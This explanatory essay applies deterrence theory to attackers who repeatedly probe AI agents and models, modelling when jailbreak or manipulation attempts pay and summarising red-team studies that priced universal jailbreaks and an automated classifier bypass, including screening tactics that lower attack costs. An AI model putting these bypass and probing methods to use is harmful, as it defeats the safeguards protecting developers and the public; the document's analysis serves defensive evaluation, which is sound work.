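# Costless probing: can an AI agent that never retaliates deter repeated attacks?

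## What is the argument that defence alone cannot deter?

Deterrence theory is the study of how one party can discourage another from harming it. One problem in the theory concerns attacks that leave the attacker no worse off when they fail. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and a customer who isn't owed a refund asks for one. The agent declines, and the customer rewords the request and asks again, trying a thousand wordings in all. After each refusal, the customer still has the same account and the same money as before. If each attempt independently has a one in 500 chance of success, a thousand attempts will yield at least one refund about 86% of the time.

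The customer is probing, which means making repeated attempts to find one that works. The agent relies on pure defence, which means it blocks attacks but does nothing to the attacker when an attack fails.

The refund request is a case of manipulation, in which an attacker uses persuasion or deceit to get an agent to make a decision it should not. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers built safeguards to prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its owner. Probing can be worthwhile for the attacker in all these cases, especially if it finds a universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in a field and can be used repeatedly.

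### Denial and punishment

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew the field's basic distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, as a strong lock does. Punishment works by threatening to harm the attacker afterwards, as with the threat of prison.

Snyder also defined deterrence more broadly than most people do, as the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye pointed out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016/17). He thought deterrence depended on the other side's "total cost-gain expectations". A threat could change those expectations, but so could a potential aggressor's conscience or its fear of losing moral standing with other countries. Snyder also allowed a narrower sense, in which deterrence means discouraging military aggression by threatening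 to respond with military force.

Whether defence alone can deter depends partly on how deterrence is defined. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), written for the US research organisation RAND, Martin Libicki recognised deterrence by both denial and punishment, but for brevity he used "deterrence" to mean only punishment and called everything else defence. In that vocabulary, it is true by definition that defence alone cannot deter. In Snyder's broad sense, it is a claim about what attackers expect to gain and lose, and it could be false.

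Nuclear strategists relied on the threat of punishment because nobody knew how to build a defence that would stop a large nuclear attack. Denial lost most of its importance and, according to Nye, people came to define deterrence mainly as punishment. The threat was also fairly workable, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and a victim would have a reasonable chance of knowing which of them had fired.

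Computer attacks are harder to trace than missile attacks. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address, while a computer virus generally does not. Attackers can route their traffic through several countries, work through proxies and leave false clues. Nye gives the example of the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase. Many people blamed Russia until 2015, when the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. A threat to punish is weaker if the defender may be unable to identify the culprit or may blame the wrong one. Denial doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because a filter stops an attack no matter who sent it. Lynn therefore expected cyber deterrence to rely more on denying benefits to attackers than on retaliation. The Pentagon's 2011 cyber strategy took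 much the same approach, but the 2015 strategy gave retaliation more weight again.

This return to denial was awkward because nuclear strategists had given up on it when defence proved too hard, and defending computer networks is hard as well. The National Research Council (2010), an arm of the US National Academies that advises the government, said that denial is by definition difficult wherever attackers generally have the upper hand. *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, casts doubt on both kinds of threat. A threat to punish attackers requires the defender to know who they are. A threat to deny them benefits requires good defences across a whole society, and decades of experience suggest that few things are harder to arrange.

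### What a failed attack costs

Denial can lower an attack's chance of success and also raise what Nye calls the attacker's "work factor", the effort an attack demands. Attackers have limited time and money, so a defence that uses these up may discourage them even if they would eventually get through. Nye thought good defences could stop most attacks by unsophisticated users, but at least some attacks by a major power's military or intelligence agencies would still succeed. In The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, he similarly gave denial a larger role against non-state actors than against major states. This is mildly encouraging for a shop with a refund agent, which is unlikely to be attacked by a foreign intelligence service.

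But defence may hardly raise the work factor. In physical war, attackers suffer losses even when they fail, which makes denial look stronger than it is elsewhere. One analogy that Nye discusses is Britain's fighter defence in 1940. British fighters kept German bombers from their targets by shooting them down, so Germany lost aircraft and crews in failed raids. Libicki cites the political scientist John Mearsheimer for the related view that states hold back from conventional war when they doubt they will win easily. An army that fails to break through still loses soldiers and tanks in the attempt. The refund agent inflicts no such losses. It lowers the customer's chance of success on each try but hardly changes the effort each try takes.

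### The argument in steps

The National Academies' *Overview, Findings, and Recommendations*, the opening chapter of the same report that doubted both kinds of threat, set out the argument in April 2009. Passive defences must work every time, the committee wrote, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. An adversary who "pays no penalty for failed attacks can continue attacking until he or she succeeds". General James Cartwright, then head of US Strategic Command, had made a similar point less clearly in 2007, when he told Congress that a purely defensive posture carried significant risks. The passage Libicki quotes from him appeals to the lessons of history and does not mention penalties for failed attacks.

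In steps, the argument is this:

1. Defences are imperfect. The chance that a single attempt succeeds, called the per-attempt success rate and written p, is above zero.
2. Failure is free. An attacker who fails loses nothing by it.
3. The attacker can repeat the attempt without limit.
4. Therefore a persistent attacker gets in sooner or later, and defence alone gives that attacker no reason to hold back.

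The first premise has good support. The National Research Council noted that attacks can vary without end, while a defence is only as strong as its weakest link. This seems at least as true of an agent that takes requests in ordinary language, since they can be worded in unlimited ways. There are exceptions, such as a shop whose payment system rejects any refund larger than the order on file, even if an attacker persuades the agent to grant it. But people tend to give agents jobs that call for judgement, which fixed rules can seldom fully replace. The open questions are how large p is for current AI systems and whether defenders can lower it by studying failed attempts.

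The second premise is never quite true, since even a hopeless request takes a few seconds to write, but it may be close. Libicki attributed the cheapness of attack partly to how rarely individual hackers run any personal risk. According to Nye, the Pentagon alone reports more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day, most of them trivial, and it is hard to see how the number could be so high if failure hurt the attackers. A single shop faces the same economics when a script rewrites a refund request a thousand times. Even a small cost matters, though, because it might be raised above the break-even point, where an attempt is no longer worthwhile. So it matters what attempts on AI systems cost today, and whether fees, bans or prosecutions could raise that cost far enough.

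The third premise holds only while the attacker can come back. A limit on requests per hour slows the customer down, and closing the account stops the requests unless the customer opens another. If the customer is willing to start again under a new name, the success of both measures depends largely on linkage, the defender's ability to tell that several accounts or requests belong to the same actor. A shop with poor linkage can ban the same person repeatedly without realising it.

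Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that p does not shrink too fast as attempts accumulate. Suppose the defender learns so much from every failure that each attempt is half as likely to succeed as the one before. An attacker whose first attempt has a one in five hundred chance then has less than a 0.4% chance of ever getting in, even with unlimited attempts. Learning can also favour the attacker, who may notice which wordings came closest. Who learns more from a failed attempt could therefore matter as much as the value of p at any one time.

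An attacker who could eventually get in may still be deterred. The National Academies committee ended its sentence by allowing that the adversary may instead choose to stop, and deterrence is about that choice. If failed attempts have no consequences, a stronger defence delays an attacker who weighs losses against gains but gives them no reason to quit. People do sometimes quit anyway, out of boredom or because they find an easier target.

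Soesanto (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, argued that attackers probably weigh costs and benefits in different ways, if they weigh them at all. He also wondered whether a very secure system might attract the most skilled and persistent attackers. He reported no correlation in the available data between cybersecurity spending and the number or probability of breaches. This is weak evidence against deterrence by denial, since organisations that expect more attacks probably spend more. Soesanto also quoted a later judgement by Libicki that seems about right: defences are worth having, but claims that they discourage attempts "need to be viewed cautiously".

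### Between doing nothing and hitting back

At a US Senate hearing in 2015, Senator Angus King complained that a country cannot "defend, defend, defend, defend and never punch back". Nye recounts the exchange and gives the Pentagon's answer, that a response to a cyberattack need not itself be a cyberattack. King had skipped the options between defending and punching back. The National Academies committee listed economic sanctions and breaking diplomatic relations among the ways to penalise an adversary, alongside computer counterattacks and cruise missile strikes. According to RAND's *U.S. Must Focus on Protecting Critical Computer Networks from Cyber Attack* (2009), Libicki suggested that the United States might first pursue diplomatic, economic and prosecutorial efforts against attackers.

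An AI agent has a similar range of options. After refusing the undeserved refund, it can do nothing more and wait for the customer to reword the request. It can attach a consequence to the attempt, either exclusion or a charge. Exclusion means refusing further dealings, for example by ending the conversation or closing the account. A charge might be a small fee on every claim, or a deposit that the customer forfeits if the claim is baseless. Or the agent can retaliate, which means harming the customer in response, beyond refusing further dealings, for example by breaking into their computer or publishing embarrassing details about them.

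The line between exclusion and retaliation depends mainly on what the attacker loses. An agent that closes an account withholds the shop's own service, while one that breaks into someone's computer damages something the shop never supplied. A deposit counts as exclusion because the customer accepted the terms before making the claim. Exclusion may still do more damage than many acts of retaliation, for example when the closed account holds ten years of email or a trader's entire income. The person on the receiving end will not always see the distinction either. The National Academies committee gave the example of a country that probes an attacker's network to learn more about the attack and regards this as defence, while the other side takes it for a hostile act.

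Nye mentions a borderline case in which the victim of an attack publishes the attacker's code. Everyone can then patch the flaw that the code relied on, which makes an expensive tool worthless. Nye calls this a form of punishment, but it looks more like defence, since the attacker loses only a way in. Losing a working exploit is still an attacker-borne cost, a term that covers anything the attacker loses by trying, including money, time or an account.

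Another advantage of publishing the code is that the victim doesn't need to know who the attacker is. The National Research Council held that all the alternatives to passive defence it considered depend on tracing an attack to a responsible party. That requirement seems too strong for an AI service. A fee on each attempt works without knowing who is asking. A ban requires the shop to recognise a returning customer, but not to know their real name. Retaliation requires identifying the right person and having enough evidence to justify harming them.

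### Why build an agent that never retaliates?

Retaliation might deter some attackers whom nothing else would, but a designer could still have good reasons to rule it out. One is the risk of punishing the wrong person. Libicki considered it worse to punish the innocent than to miss the guilty. A wrongly accused party may become a new enemy, and if punishment falls on everyone alike, people gain nothing by behaving well. An AI agent often has only an account and some lines of text to go on, and many strange or repeated requests come from honest people who are confused. Any defence will produce some false blocks, in which the system refuses or bans a legitimate user. The shop can usually reverse a false block and apologise, but it may be unable to undo an attack on the wrong person's computer.

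Someone might also provoke such a mistake on purpose. Nye notes that governments want fairly high confidence about the source of an attack before they respond, partly because a malicious third party could be trying to draw them into a fight. Similarly, a person who wanted to hurt a rival could easily attack a retaliating agent under the rival's name, so that the agent strikes back at the rival. Prompt injection makes the danger more direct, since an attacker who can steer an agent into paying a refund can plausibly steer it into attacking a chosen victim.

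An ability to retaliate also has to be governed. The National Academies committee compared passive defence to giving the public bulletproof vests against armed criminals. Giving out vests raises fairly simple policy questions, mostly about how to improve them and distribute them more widely. A government that arms its police has to decide how to train them, when they may shoot, who gives the orders, how they tell criminals from bystanders and who is liable when something goes wrong. A company that let its agent retaliate would face most of these questions too, for software that may be holding thousands of conversations at once.

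Anyone who retaliates also has to expect a counterattack. Libicki observed that police in developed countries can punish criminals without much fear of reprisal, because the public accepts their authority and they can call on overwhelming force. Between equals, each attack may provoke another. A shop's agent has no police powers, and it also may not know where to find an attacker who knows exactly where to find the shop.

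Finally, the National Academies committee warned that a nation able to attack in its own defence can use the same ability for other purposes. Likewise, an agent with the means to hurt attackers could hurt other people, on its owner's orders or by mistake. A designer who leaves those means out does not have to guard against their misuse or accidental use.

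## When does it pay an attacker to keep trying?

A simple model shows when an attacker has reason to keep trying. Let V be the value of a success to the attacker (the prize) and c the cost of each attempt in money, time and effort. With a per-attempt success rate of p, an attempt brings in pV on average, so trying pays when

pV > c

The break-even cost per request is pV. If the undeserved refund is worth $50 and each request has a one in 500 chance of succeeding, the break-even cost is 10 cents. At that level, it doesn't pay to keep typing requests by hand for someone who values the minute each one takes at more than 10 cents, but it does pay to keep running a script that produces each request for a hundredth of a cent.

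If each attempt takes effort c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, for an expected total effort of c/p. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over a conversation, uses the same ratio. It divides an attacker's average effort by the success rate, then rates a defence by dividing the result with the defence by the result without it. On this measure, halving p has the same effect as doubling c.

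The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if p is one in a hundred, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400. A cap on tries helps most when p is low. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied AI models that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. By their formulas, a solver that is right 40% of the time has a 78% chance of getting through if it is allowed three tries, and it uses about two of them on average. If p were one in a thousand, the same cap would limit the attacker's chance of success to 0.3%.

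An attacker who knows p learns nothing from failing. If the first attempt was worth making, so is the thousandth, because the odds and the prize are the same. When c is zero, any p above zero justifies trying, and the attacker never has a reason to stop. This is the simplest form of the argument that defence alone cannot deter. In practice, attempts still take time. At a thousand attempts a day, an attacker facing a p of one in a billion would need about 2,700 years on average to succeed.

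An attacker may also spend much more or less than the expected amount. About half of attackers succeed within 0.7/p attempts, while one in twenty needs more than 3/p. Someone with little money may run out before succeeding, but starting still makes sense because each attempt they can afford is worth more than it costs.

### Adding a loss after failure

So far the attacker has paid the same whether an attempt succeeds or fails. Now suppose that after a failure the defender notices with probability d, and that the attacker then loses something worth L, such as an account. Trying pays when

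pV > c + (1 − p)dL

Suppose an attacker is after a $10,000 prize, each attempt costs almost nothing and has a one in a thousand chance of success, and each failure has a one in two chance of being detected. If the attacker loses a $2 account when caught, each failure costs $1 on average. Success takes about a thousand attempts, so it costs about $1,000 and leaves a profit of about $9,000. If the attacker instead loses an identity that costs $50 to replace, each failure costs $25 on average and success costs about $25,000. The attack no longer pays, even though the success rate is the same and nobody has retaliated.

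The break-even loss in this example is about $20 per failure. Whether the attacker's average loss reaches that level depends on d as much as on the price of an identity. If the defender caught only one failure in ten, the $50 identity would add $5 to the cost of each failure, success would cost about $5,000, and the attack would be profitable again. Expensive identities and good detection are therefore each of little use without the other.

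Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that counts of successful jailbreaks don't reflect this risk, since every further request gives the defender another opportunity to notice and step in. If d is one half, the chance of getting through ten failures unnoticed is about one in a thousand. Their proposed score gives less credit for successful attacks that took more requests, with a reduction of at most 20% in their experiments. They chose that penalty rather than measuring it, and they do not say how well any particular detector works.

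### Replaceable losses and permanent bans

In both examples the attacker could buy another account and continue. Suppose instead that the defender recognises a banned attacker forever, whatever name they use. Each attempt then ends the search in success with probability p and in a ban with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

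which is about 0.2% with the numbers above. The attacker makes two attempts on average before the search ends. When p is much smaller than d, the cap is roughly p/d, so a defender who caught only one failure in a hundred would leave the attacker a 9% chance.

A loss that the attacker can replace adds a cost to each attempt, and a high enough cost can deter them altogether. A permanent ban instead limits the number of attempts. This keeps each attacker's chance of success low, but it may not deter anyone, because a 0.2% chance of $10,000 is still worth about $20, and an attacker with no other use for the account has no reason to pass that up. If a thousand separate people each make their two or so attempts, the chance that at least one gets in is back to about 86%.

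That $20 is the dividing line between the two cases. A new identity has an expected value of $20 to the attacker, so it makes sense to keep buying identities as long as each costs less than that. Whether a ban is really permanent therefore depends on whether a new identity can be linked to the old one and on how much it costs.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat a ban as time an attacker loses getting a new account. They describe how a hypothetical AI developer could estimate the effort needed to get round its safeguards. The developer hires testers to look for jailbreaks, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds time to their totals. It avoids real bans because constant interruptions would make the results erratic. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks that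 a banned user would face when opening a new account. This seems a sensible way to handle bans that attackers can get round with some work. If some attackers could never get a new account, the method would overstate the danger, which is safer for a developer than understating it.

### Attackers who are unsure there is a way in

Real attackers seldom know p. They may not even know that any weakness exists, and then failure does teach them something. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is an even chance that a system has a weakness. If it does, each attempt succeeds with probability one in a hundred, and if it doesn't, no attempt ever will. After n failures, the attacker's belief that there is a weakness has fallen from one half to

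(1 − p)^n / ((1 − p)^n + 1)

If the attacker can win the prize only once, the next attempt is worth making while this belief exceeds c/(pV). With a prize of $10,000, pV is $100, so an attacker paying $5 a try quits once the belief falls below 5%.

| Cost per try | Failures before quitting | Chance of having found a weakness by then, if one exists |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50 | Never starts | 0% |
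| $25 | About 110 | 67% |
| $5 | About 300 | 95% |
| A twentieth of a cent | About 1,200 | More than 99.999% |
| Nothing | Never quits | 100% in the long run |

Cutting the cost of an attempt ten-thousandfold, from $5 to a twentieth of a cent, only quadruples the number of attempts the attacker makes before quitting, because the attacker's belief that an attempt can succeed falls so quickly after the first few hundred failures. If attempts are free, the attacker never quits, because that belief never reaches zero and any chance of success makes a free attempt worthwhile.

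This kind of discouragement does little to protect a weak system. If the system has a real weakness, an attacker paying $5 has a 95% chance of finding it before giving up. Most attackers who give up without finding a weakness were probing systems that had none.

A reputation for being secure can do more, since it works before the first attempt. An attacker who must pay $5 a try and initially thinks the chance of a weakness is below 5% won't start, even if a weakness exists. This is deterrence by denial, and it requires c to be above zero. When trying is free, the same attacker may as well test whether the agent is secure.

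The example assumes that a weakness is either there, with a known p, or absent. An attacker who thinks p could be almost anything gives up more slowly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of success rates across harmful requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After n failures, an attacker who started with such a curve in mind would put the chance of success on the next try at α/(α + β + n). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values the paper uses in a simulation, and a $10,000 prize, the attacker would quit after about 800 failures at $5 a try, or about 8 million at a twentieth of a cent. The difference is so large because long runs of failure are much weaker evidence against a one in a million weakness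 than against a one in a hundred weakness, and at the lower price even one in a million is worth pursuing.

### Prizes that can be won repeatedly

A customer who discovers a wording that sometimes produces a refund can use it again tomorrow. Finding the weakness is then worth more than a single prize, which is a reason to search for longer. Economists study this problem as "strategic experimentation", in which players choose between doing nothing and paying for a gamble that may or may not be any good. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, give the rule for a single player. In the notation used here, the player quits when the belief that the gamble is good falls below

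c(1 − δ) / (c(1 − δ) + (pV − c)(1 − δ(1 − p)))

where δ, the discount factor, says how much a gain from the next attempt is worth compared with the same gain now. Take the attacker who pays $5 a try for a $10,000 prize, and let δ be 0.999. If the prize can be won repeatedly, the cutoff falls from 5% to about 0.5%, and the attacker persists for about 530 failures instead of 300. A more patient attacker would go on for longer still.

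In that model, a success shows that the gamble is good, but each later attempt can still fail. A universal jailbreak works more reliably, so the original rule for a one-time prize applies, with V as the total value the attacker expects to get from the jailbreak before someone patches it. That could easily be hundreds of times the value of a single answer.

Renault and colleagues mainly study two players who can see each other's attempts but not the results. Each may take the other's persistence as a sign of success, and together they try at least as often as they would if results were public. Attackers who can see one another's attempts might encourage each other in the same way. But if the gamble is worthless, both players eventually stop. Like a lone attacker's discouragement, this depends on players having to give something up to make each attempt.

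### Attempts that are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Many attempts are near-copies, so k tries tend to have a lower overall chance of success than the formula gives. Suppose the customer's thousand wordings of the refund request fall into ten groups, and the wordings in each group succeed or fail together. If each group has a one in 500 chance of working, the customer's overall chance is about 2%, compared with 86% for a thousand independent tries.

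In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) allow for this when they estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Their research organisation, FAR.AI, tested the safeguards of several leading models. Their estimate refines c/p. They multiply the price of a request by the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker tries before one works, and by the number of requests needed to check each candidate. They raise the estimate when the successful candidates share most of their parts, on the grounds that ten variations on one trick are closer to one discovery than to ten. An attacker who wants a reusable jailbreak must confirm that it works reliably, so a sensible attacker screens candidates with a few requests and tests only the promising ones at length.

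Success rates also differ between requests, so using an average p in the formula can be misleading. If an attacker has two goals, one with a 2% success rate per try and one that is impossible, the average is 1%. With that average, the formula gives a 98% success rate after 400 tries at each goal, but the true rate across the two goals is about 50%.

Feng and colleagues found such differences in practice. They made random changes to the text of 159 harmful requests and sent them to GPT-4.1-mini. About 77% of the requests succeeded at least once within 100 tries, and about 93% did within 1,000. Roughly two thirds of the requests that failed in the first 100 tries therefore succeeded in the next 900, so a hundred failed attempts were poor evidence of safety. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model, and today's best-defended models may behave differently. Feng and colleagues' theory implies that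 the share of requests that have never succeeded falls as a power of the number of tries, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law. It is therefore risky to extrapolate far beyond the number of attempts actually made.

If some requests are easy and others hard, most successes should come early. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes this pattern for one automated method that refines its attempts in steps. Of the method's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and the yield had dropped sharply by the third. An attacker who sees this decline has reason to switch to a different request or method, even if each attempt takes little effort.

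Attempts may also be linked because the attacker adjusts after each failure. Wang and colleagues compared the success rates that the independence formula predicts for three tries with the rates for a model that had access to its earlier failures. On one type of puzzle, the formula predicted 66% and the model succeeded 40% of the time. On another, the formula predicted zero because the model had never succeeded in single tries, but it again reached 40%. They ran only five rounds per puzzle type, so 40% means two successes, and chance could explain much of the gap. Across nine puzzle types, the averages were close, at 21% predicted and 24% observed. The formula seems a reasonable first guess for a short run of attempts, though learning on either side could make it less accurate over longer runs.

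### Systems with no weakness left

If p is exactly zero, repeated attempts never succeed. This may be true of refunds above the order value when the payment system rejects them all. An attacker who doesn't know this and loses nothing by trying still has no reason to stop. The shop is protected even though it hasn't deterred anyone, and it may be content with that, except that it still has to pay for answering the requests.

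Testing alone can't show that a system is in this position. If n independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, so ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 straight failures. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for two of the models they tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They reported a minimum cost of finding one, if one exists, and said that the result does not guarantee security. That minimum depends partly on how long the testers searched. Ten times as many attempts, all failures, would have made it about ten times as high for the same model.

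Even when an attacker only repeats the same request, p can vary widely between systems. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. None succeeded when tried once. When they sent each one 100 times, an automated judge counted at least one success for half of them, and a rough check by hand put the share at 42%. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues sent 360 unaltered requests ten times each to four leading models. Only 17 of the 1,440 combinations of request and model produced a success, 15 of them on Grok 4.5. The comparison is imperfect because the second study used far fewer repetitions, but it suggests that merely repeating a request is a poor strategy against the newer models.

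Some apparent successes are false. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers and each request gets 50 tries, about 40% of requests would count as successes even if p were zero. Attackers can make this mistake too. A customer knows at once whether the refund has arrived, but someone who extracts instructions for a dangerous task may be unable to tell whether they are right. c should include the time spent checking or the losses from acting on a wrong answer.

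### The attacker's time and other targets

If an attacker could gain s by spending the time and effort of each attempt on something else, attacking this target is worthwhile only when pV − c exceeds s. A target can therefore discourage an attacker without penalizing failure, provided that an easier target is available. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and warn that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another that will help them.

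This still deters attacks on the better-defended company, but it may only move them to other targets. It fails against attackers who want something that only one target has, such as a particular person's medical records. It also fails against attackers who don't have to choose between targets, such as those using a script that costs almost nothing to run and can probe every shop on the internet at once.

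Clymer and colleagues account for people's limited patience by estimating how long would-be attackers are willing to spend on a harmful project and how much of that time safeguards would use up. They concentrate on novices with less than $30,000 and on projects that take more than two weeks. Their model fixes the number of projects started each year, so safeguards reduce harm only by leaving attackers too little time to finish, not by discouraging them from starting. This is a cautious assumption for a developer, and it means that a safeguard can be worth having even if it deters nobody. The result is less reassuring when attackers automate the search, because safeguards then use up mostly computer time.

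## What do repeated attacks on AI systems cost today?

Companies that sell access to their models by the request charge for the text a model reads and writes, so each failed attack costs a paying attacker a little money. A customer arguing with a shop's refund agent pays nothing for failed attempts, because the shop pays for the text. The best measurements come from attacks the attacker pays for, where testers can send a public model thousands of jailbreak attempts and add up the bill.

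### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 Timm and colleagues attacked the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They gathered 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 by intuition.

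The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field. Running every variant on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the testers screened them in stages. They first tried each variant on eight requests per field and kept it only in the fields where it succeeded on at least half. In those fields, they then tried it on 24 new requests, with the same pass mark. If a variant passed both screens in a field, they ran it on the full set of 72 requests for that field and applied the 75% standard only to those results.

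The testers used software to judge whether each jailbreak had succeeded. When people labelled 600 of the answers, they found that the software had counted about 2% of the failures as successes and about 24% of the successes as failures, so the testers probably undercounted jailbreaks on the weaker models. They did not check whether the dangerous instructions were correct, which a real attacker would need to do.

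Random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester's own variants produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither approach produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Timm and colleagues calculated their headline prices by dividing what they spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks it found, which gives about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is c/p again, with each variant counted as one attempt. On Grok 4.5, a variant cost about $3.70 to test and one in 16 worked. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost about $5 and one in 56 worked. Every variant involved at least 40 requests, so a single request cost at most about 9 cents on Grok 4.5 and 13 cents on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

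The success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. About 6% of the random variants worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were about 2% and 46%. The headline prices are for an attacker who combines techniques at random, and a skilled attacker would need far fewer tries.

### What one attacker would pay

An average over 63 jailbreaks is not quite what an attacker who needs only one would expect to pay. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate with their refined version of c/p, which allows for near-copies and for the tests each candidate needs. They assumed an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and gives each survivor about 100 tests in all. These are their estimates:

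| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | More than $14,200 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | More than $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | More than $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | More than $14,200 |

The quick first screen saves the attacker money because a refusal comes back at once, so the attacker can move on to the next candidate. Someone who gave every candidate the full set of tests would pay $719 instead of $102 for a chemical jailbreak of Grok 4.5, and about $3,300 instead of $307 for one of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the fields where the testers found jailbreaks, screening cut the cost by a factor of five to 11.

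The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI used the simple average to put the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber field at $24. The second estimate is $206, or $954 without screening. The models rank in the same order under every method. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, so FAR.AI overstated its results when it wrote in the post that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field.

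Biology may be different because companies filter biological requests more heavily. When the testers sent these requests without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5's service rejected more than 80% before the model wrote anything, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejected nearly all. Both services rejected few requests at that stage in most other fields. Such filters can't be the only good defence, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every chemical attack even though its service let through nearly all the chemical requests sent without a jailbreak.

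### What the $14,200 bound means

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. The testers used this kind of bound wherever they had found nothing. After 1,000 failures, the 3/n formula puts the share of random candidates that would work below about three in a thousand. If the pool contains a universal jailbreak at all, an attacker drawing from the same pool would need more than about 330 candidates on average to find one.

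The bound is less useful than a price. It is the same for all 12 combinations of model and field without a find, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. It applies to an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. It also covers only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers. They considered these more expensive but often more effective against strong defences.

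A researcher claims to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic reviewed the examples and concluded that some did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion. But even if the jailbreak did work on a few requests, that would not contradict FAR.AI's result, which concerns only universal jailbreaks.

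Whether $14,200 would deter an attacker depends on what they stand to gain. It is far too much to spend on a single undeserved refund. The novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case had up to $30,000 to spend, so some of them could afford it if they were willing to risk about half their money on a search that might find nothing.

### Costs outside the estimates

Timm and colleagues assumed that the attacker already has the researchers' tools. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect the techniques, write software to combine them and build a way to judge the answers. Some of the building blocks take about 15 minutes to find with an ordinary web search, according to FAR.AI's launch post, but the rest of the work would take longer. The prices are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would spend.

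The formula also leaves out the cost of lost accounts, which amounts to setting L to zero in the earlier model. The average random search on Grok 4.5 takes at least 640 requests. If the company closed the attacker's account after every 50 requests and each new account cost $5, the $58 cost would roughly double.

Automation can make each attempt even cheaper. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reports that an automated search by the UK AI Security Institute defeated the classifiers (filters for harmful exchanges) of two leading AI companies. The search cost $330 for 660,000 queries in one case and $210 for 800,000 in the other, and it used accounts exempt from bans.

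At $330, each query cost a twentieth of a cent. That is less than a hundredth of the maximum possible cost of a request in FAR.AI's tests, probably because the filters cut most exchanges short. Under this kind of pricing, a request costs the attacker least when the service refuses it at once, so a failed attempt can cost less than a successful one. But the two sums don't include months of research and development. Davies and colleagues also point out that one of the companies designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

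Attackers' time costs much more than their queries if it is priced at an hourly wage. Davies and colleagues describe an earlier contest in which people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of one of the two systems, over more than 300,000 chats, and found one fully universal jailbreak. At $30 an hour, their labour would have cost more than $100,000, but the organisers had offered at most $15,000 for such a jailbreak. Many contestants presumably took part for the challenge as well as the money, and some attackers outside contests may have the same motives.

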